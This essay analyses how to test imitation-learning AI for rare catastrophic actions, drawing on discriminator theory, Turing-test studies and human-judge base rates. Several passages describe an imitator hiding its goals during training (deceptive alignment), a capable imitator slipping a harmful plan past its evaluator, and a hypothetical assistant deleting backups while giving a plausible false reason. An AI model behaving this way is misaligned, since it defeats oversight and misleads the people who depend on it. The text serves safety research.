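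A richer class of single-example tests can detect more but needs more data, roughly in proportion to its capacity divided by ε². Livni and Mansour illustrate this with n possible outcomes. If the class contains a test for every set of outcomes, it measures total variation distance and needs a number of samples proportional to n. If it contains only tests for individual outcomes, it needs far fewer samples, but each test may show a difference of only about 1/n even when the distributions are far apart. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) finds the same tradeoff in neural networks. Results on a sample carry over to the whole distribution when the set of discriminators is small, but a small set may fail to distinguish distributions that differ.

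### What next-token training guarantees

Limiting the discriminator's size also makes a positive result possible. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that minimising the ordinary training loss can produce a language model that no discriminator of a given size can distinguish from the training distribution with an advantage greater than ε. The discriminator sees the start of a real text, followed by the next k tokens from either the real text or the model.

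The proof turns a successful discriminator into a better model. Suppose the discriminator outputs 1 more often for the model's continuations than for real ones, and the difference in rates (its advantage) is α. Multiplying the probability of each continuation it flags by e^(−α), then rescaling, lowers the model's average loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. A somewhat larger network can carry out this correction internally. So if making the network slightly larger reduces the minimum loss by less than ε²/(4k), no discriminator of the given size can have an advantage above ε, and this holds without anyone having to find or train a discriminator.

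For rare actions, the difficulty is again that ε must be very small. The spurious actions in example (b) give any discriminator an advantage of at most 0.0001. Ruling out an advantage of that size over 20 tokens would require that the loss no longer improve by even about one ten-billionth of a nat per token. The theorem's bound on model size grows as 1/ε⁴, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound by a trillion. These figures are pessimistic for example (b), where removing the spurious actions completely would improve the loss by 0.0001 nats per action, or about 0.000005 nats per token. But the proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, which real training may not do.

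The guarantee covers k tokens after a human-written beginning, but not what the model does once its own output has led it into a context that no person would have created.

### Would a catastrophic imitator be easy to recognise?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the most dangerous errors would also be the most obvious. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easily distinguishable from one". Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why training would correct much smaller errors but leave this one.

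This is a good reason to expect that a capable imitator will not normally behave catastrophically, but it is weaker evidence about small probabilities. A judge who sees a catastrophic action may recognise at once that no person would take it, but if the imitator takes it with probability 1 in a million, the judge will probably have to examine about a million actions to see it. Removing the action would also barely improve the training loss. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation is probably safe, which is compatible with errors of this size. Their claim also concerns imitators that nobody optimises further. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed that an optimiser that stays close to an imitator can still make the imitator's improbable actions common.

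Critics also question how well the human record predicts what people would do with power that nobody has had. If an imitator could take control of the world, the relevant p would be the probability that a person with the same ability would do so. Human demonstrations give no direct evidence of that probability, and some people might well abuse such power, even if few would choose extinction.

Another dispute is about how capable the discriminator must be. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed training an imitator against an evaluator that tries to tell it from a human. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* gives the case for safety. People are very unlikely to act catastrophically, so an evaluator that can recognise catastrophic consequences can treat them as a sign of the imitator. The imitator then has an incentive to avoid them, and the system can reject any action that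 the evaluator attributes to the imitator.

Rejecting individual actions avoids the problem with accuracy, because the classifier judges each action separately. With an ideal classifier, rejecting every action for which D is below 1/11 would remove every action whose probability the imitator overestimates more than tenfold. A real classifier does this only if it judges rare actions correctly, and an optimiser that searches for high-scoring actions may find ones that the classifier misjudges.

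Christiano's proposal also requires the evaluator and the imitator to be roughly equal in ability. If the imitator is much more capable, it could pursue a harmful plan through steps that look ordinary to the evaluator. One suggested remedy is to let the evaluator see the imitator's internal computations. Recognising a harmful plan there should be no harder than devising it, so an evaluator at least as capable as the imitator could notice a plan that no human would make. Sceptics reply that developers may not have an evaluator this good by the time they need one. The evaluator must also remember the imitator's earlier strategies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns that if the evaluator trains only against the current strategy, the two could cycle through strategies indefinitely.

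A discriminator can't help if the imitator differs from people only after deployment. In the deceptive alignment argument, part of the model has its own goals and imitates people during training so that training won't change it. Then q would equal p in every comparison before deployment, however capable the discriminator and however large the sample.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that this story applies to imitators. First, training selects the model's components only for accurate predictions, so a component need not believe that its choices affect anything after the current computation. Second, throughout training, the deceptive part could do nothing useful except approve the output of another part that actually imitates people. Something that always gave the same answer could do that equally well, so training would tend to replace the deceptive part with something that improves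 predictions. They concede that this argument is not conclusive. It concerns how training works, and if it is wrong, no test on data from before deployment would show that.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising bad imitation. Its imitator can ask the human demonstrator for help, like the pessimistic imitator described earlier. The guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time.

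## Human judges as detectors of implausible actions

A trained classifier learns only from its examples, but a human judge also understands why people do things. If an office assistant answered every customer with a blank message, a judge could immediately say that no employee would do that, without data on how often employees send blank messages. The judge imagines having the employee's job and finds no motive or mistake that would lead to the action. This understanding comes from a lifetime of experience with people, so it can cover actions that the record of employee behavior is far too small to contain.

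### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A judge's hit rate is the share of spurious actions the judge flags as inhuman. The false-alarm rate is the share of human actions the judge flags. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. If half of all actions were spurious, 98 percent of this judge's flags would be right.

In example (b), 1 in 10,000 of the imitator's actions is spurious. Out of a million actions, the judge flags 90 of the 100 spurious ones, but also about 20,000 (2 percent) of the other 999,900, so only about 0.45 percent of the flags are right.

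Being stricter helps a little. Signal detection theory separates a judge's sensitivity from the criterion, which is how much evidence the judge wants before flagging something. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who guesses has a d′ of zero, and the judge above has a d′ of 3.3. With the same d′ and a stricter criterion, the judge might catch 70 percent of spurious actions and wrongly flag 0.25 percent of human ones. About 2.8 percent of the flags would then be right, but the judge would miss 30 of the 100 spurious actions instead of 10.

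Filtering the actions first, for instance with a classifier, works better. If the filter raises the spurious share to 1 in 100, and the judge's original rates still hold for the remaining actions, 31 percent of the flags are correct. But the judge can't catch anything the filter has removed.

### More judges and shared blind spots

Several judges can do much better than one if their mistakes are independent. The table applies different rules to example (b), using judges with the original rates of 90 and 2 percent. In the last column, half of each judge's false alarms come from the same 1 percent of human actions, which look inhuman to every judge.

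| An action is flagged if | Hit rate | False-alarm rate, independent mistakes | Flags that are right, independent mistakes | Flags that are right, half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 90% | 2% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Two out of two do | 81% | 0.04% | 17% | 0.8% |
| Three out of three do | 73% | 0.0008% | 90% | 0.7% |
| At least three out of five do | 99% | 0.008% | 56% | 1.0% |

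When judges all raise the same false alarms, adding more judges cannot raise the share of correct flags above about 1 percent. Shared misses set a similar limit on the hit rate. If one in ten spurious actions looks normal to every judge, a larger panel will still miss those actions.

### Turing tests

In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this fell to 36 percent without the character. The published version of the research, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026),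 found that three current systems could be picked as the human at least half the time. One of them, GPT-5, was picked in 59 percent of fifteen-minute conversations in a replication with 205 new participants, according to Dolan. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish as well, from an experiment that 36 people completed.

A perfect imitator would win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of the time, so judges could distinguish it from people, but they usually mistook it for the human. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73 percent of the time. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that q is close to p, even for ordinary conversation.

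In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether judges fail to tell AI answers from human ones because the differences are gone or because the judges don't use them. They showed 3,824 people a short story about a social situation, with one human and one AI answer to a question about it. Each person made a single choice, with some asked to find the AI answer and others the human one.

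| Judges and source of the AI answers | d′, finding the AI answer | d′, finding the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

A simple statistical model using 12 features of the text, such as length and punctuation, could still identify the source of GPT-5's answers with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent for GPT-4. But people continued to treat long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 and no longer worked for GPT-5. Adding more judges who share this outdated idea would not correct the error. People who often used chatbots relied less on length.

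Judges may also need to know the people the imitator copies. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers using ten years of private messages, then asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. Thirteen chose correctly, which is too few to distinguish from guessing. The paper cites earlier work in which imitations of a particular person failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

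### Experienced readers and classifiers

The best results come from people who know what machine writing looks like. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 300 articles, half of them written by AI. On the first 60, four people with little experience of using AI for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and 52 percent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used AI for writing flagged an average of 93 percent of the AI articles and 4 percent of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once, when it missed an AI article.

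The experts made up for each other's weaknesses because they looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept using the names Emily and Sarah, another paid attention to how natural the quotations sounded, and a third relied heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author. The third expert's hit rate fell to 17 percent when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer model that used more contractions and slang. It fell to zero when the researchers also told the model how to avoid detection. The majority vote still correctly identified all 30 articles in that batch as AI-written.

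Even this panel might be no use for example (b). It made no false alarms on 150 human articles, but by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2 percent, the same as for the single judge above. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the panel would have to judge 30,000 human articles without a false alarm. At the study's rate of $2 per judgment, that would cost $300,000. We could then say at least about half of the panel's flags in example (b) would be right, provided it caught spurious actions as reliably as it caught AI articles.

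People and classifiers also detect different faults. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested both on GPT-2 text. The human judges were university students who had practised on ten examples.

| How GPT-2 chose its words | Students' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the 40 most probable tokens | 64% | 88% |
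| From the top 96 percent of probability | 77% | 81% |
| From all tokens | 71% | 79% |

Sampling only from the most probable tokens removes the odd words and contradictions that people notice. It also makes common words too frequent, which a classifier detects easily but people hardly notice. This suggests that human judges could help test rare actions, since people are good at noticing absurd choices from the tail of the distribution.

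Two students agreed about an excerpt 59 percent of the time, which is about what we would expect from judges who are each right 71 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. A panel of students should therefore have done considerably better than one student.

### Average style and rare actions

None of these experiments measures how well judges catch rare bad actions. Half the items came from a machine, and judges could look for signs of its style anywhere in a text. Russell and colleagues found that 53 percent of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary and 36 percent mentioned sentence structure. But an imitator could write exactly like an employee and still delete the backups once in a million decisions. Zhao and colleagues left out answers that misunderstood the story so that judges could not use bad reasoning as a clue. That makes sense for a study of style, but it removes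 the kind of error that matters most here.

There is evidence from other fields that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Spurious actions in example (b) are 100 times rarer than the targets in that early experiment, so a hit rate measured on a balanced set of actions is probably too optimistic.

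Part of the effect may come from a change in the judges' criterion, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses it in these terms. If judges who rarely see a target simply start to require more evidence before reporting one, their false alarms should fall too, as they did for the stricter judge above.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments in which researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was adding short periods with many targets and telling people whether they were right, and it also increased false alarms. A tester could do something similar by planting nonsense actions, as in the earlier check on classifiers, and would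 also learn how often judges catch such actions when they are rare.

### Combining judgments with the imitator's probabilities

Judges see actions one at a time, so they can't tell when an imitator repeats a few safe replies and leaves out everything else. The imitator's probabilities can show this. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) combines human judgments with the imitator's probabilities in a measure called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation).

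The ideal classifier needs only p(a) and q(a). Since p(a) is unknown, the researchers instead asked 20 online workers how typical each sentence was and averaged their ratings. They plotted each human and machine sentence by its average rating and its log-probability per word under the model. A classifier then guessed each sentence's source from its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice this classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the sources are indistinguishable and 0 if the classifier is always right.

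For a model that wrote news headlines, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 seemed to be a great improvement when the classifier used only human ratings, with the score rising from 0.58 to 0.92. When the classifier also used the model's probabilities, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. The ratings helped detect nonsense, such as a headline about vaccines that were "effective against go-it-alone study says", while the probabilities showed what the model had stopped writing. For example, the model gave almost no probability to the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which people found perfectly typical.

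Hashimoto and colleagues point out that HUSE can show that a model is poor but not that it is good, because the ratings may miss something that a better classifier would use. HUSE is also an average, so even with perfect information the imitator of example (b) would score 0.9999. The individual points are more useful for rare actions. If the imitator gives an action a fairly high probability and people find it very atypical, the tester should look at that action first.

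### Asking the imitator to explain itself

Some actions make sense only to someone who knows the reason for them. If an assistant moves a company's backups to another server, a judge may not be able to tell whether this is routine maintenance or the first step of something no employee would do. Human experts do puzzling things too, so a judge who flags everything puzzling will raise many false alarms.

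Arbital's *Imitation and justification* describes Paul Christiano's proposal to have people give a reason for every action they demonstrate. The imitator learns to produce both, and the evaluator tries to distinguish its pairs of actions and reasons from human ones. With the reasons, the evaluator can give a low score to a complicated action that doesn't serve any goal a person would claim to have. When the system acts, it discards the reason.

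In a more elaborate version, one player, Alice, proposes and defends an action, and another, Bob, criticises her defence. A human sometimes takes one of the roles, and the evaluator reads the whole argument before guessing who was human. If people usually win such arguments, the evaluator can treat winning as a sign of being human, so the AI players have to learn to argue well.

The objection is that this trains the imitator to give reasons the evaluator will accept, whether or not they have anything to do with the action. An assistant that deletes the backups might write that company policy is to keep them for only 90 days. An employee could easily write the same thing, and a judge who doesn't know the policy will probably accept it.

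People are not especially good at spotting machine-written justifications. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time, and in particularly hard moral cases they favoured the AI's justifications.

Even a model that hasn't been trained to persuade can give a wrong account of its own reasons. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 how it had told AI answers from human ones. It usually named features that did predict its choices, but it often got their direction wrong. For example, it said detail was a sign of AI, but it tended to label detailed answers as human. People's explanations matched their own choices better.

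I think the proposal still helps, because the judge can check a stated reason, for example by looking up the retention policy. But the check is limited by the judge's access to the facts, and a false reason for a one-in-a-million action will hardly ever come up during training.

### "No human would" and "one human in a million would"

A judge can decide that no human would do something by looking for a reason to do it and finding none. Judges can often do this well, and example (b) requires it. Example (a) is much harder. Anyone can imagine an angry employee deleting the backups, so a judge will say that a person might do it. That answer is correct, but it would be the same whether people did it once in 100 decisions or once in 100 million, so it can't show that the imitator does it 100 times too often.

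The tester could instead ask judges for a number. Some evidence suggests that groups can rank things by how common they are. Hashimoto and colleagues collected typicality ratings for text from Reddit, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence occurred. If those frequencies had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, predictions from the ratings would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5, which is accurate enough to notice a hundredfold error.

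But that result covers sentences with a measurable frequency, and a sentence that never occurs has no log frequency. At the bottom of a rating scale, an action people take once in a million decisions may get the same lowest score as one they take once in 100 million. Averaging over more people doesn't solve this, because it reduces random errors but not shared ones. If individual guesses are typically off by a factor of ten in random directions, the average of 20 guesses on a logarithmic scale is typically off by a factor of only about 1.7, but if everyone guesses ten times too high, the average is also ten times too high.

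Breaking the question into steps may work better, much as multilevel splitting does for the imitator. Suppose an employee deletes the backups only after four things have happened, each with a probability of 1 in 100 given the ones before. Judges probably have a better sense of 1 in 100 than of 1 in 100 million, and the tester can check some of the steps against company records. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If all four estimates are twice too high, the product is 16 times too high. With either error, the tester could still detect that the imitator had overestimated the probability a hundredfold.

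This works only if the judges think of every way the action can happen. If they consider revenge and forget that a tired employee might type the wrong command, their estimate of p could be far too low, and an accurate imitator would look dangerous.
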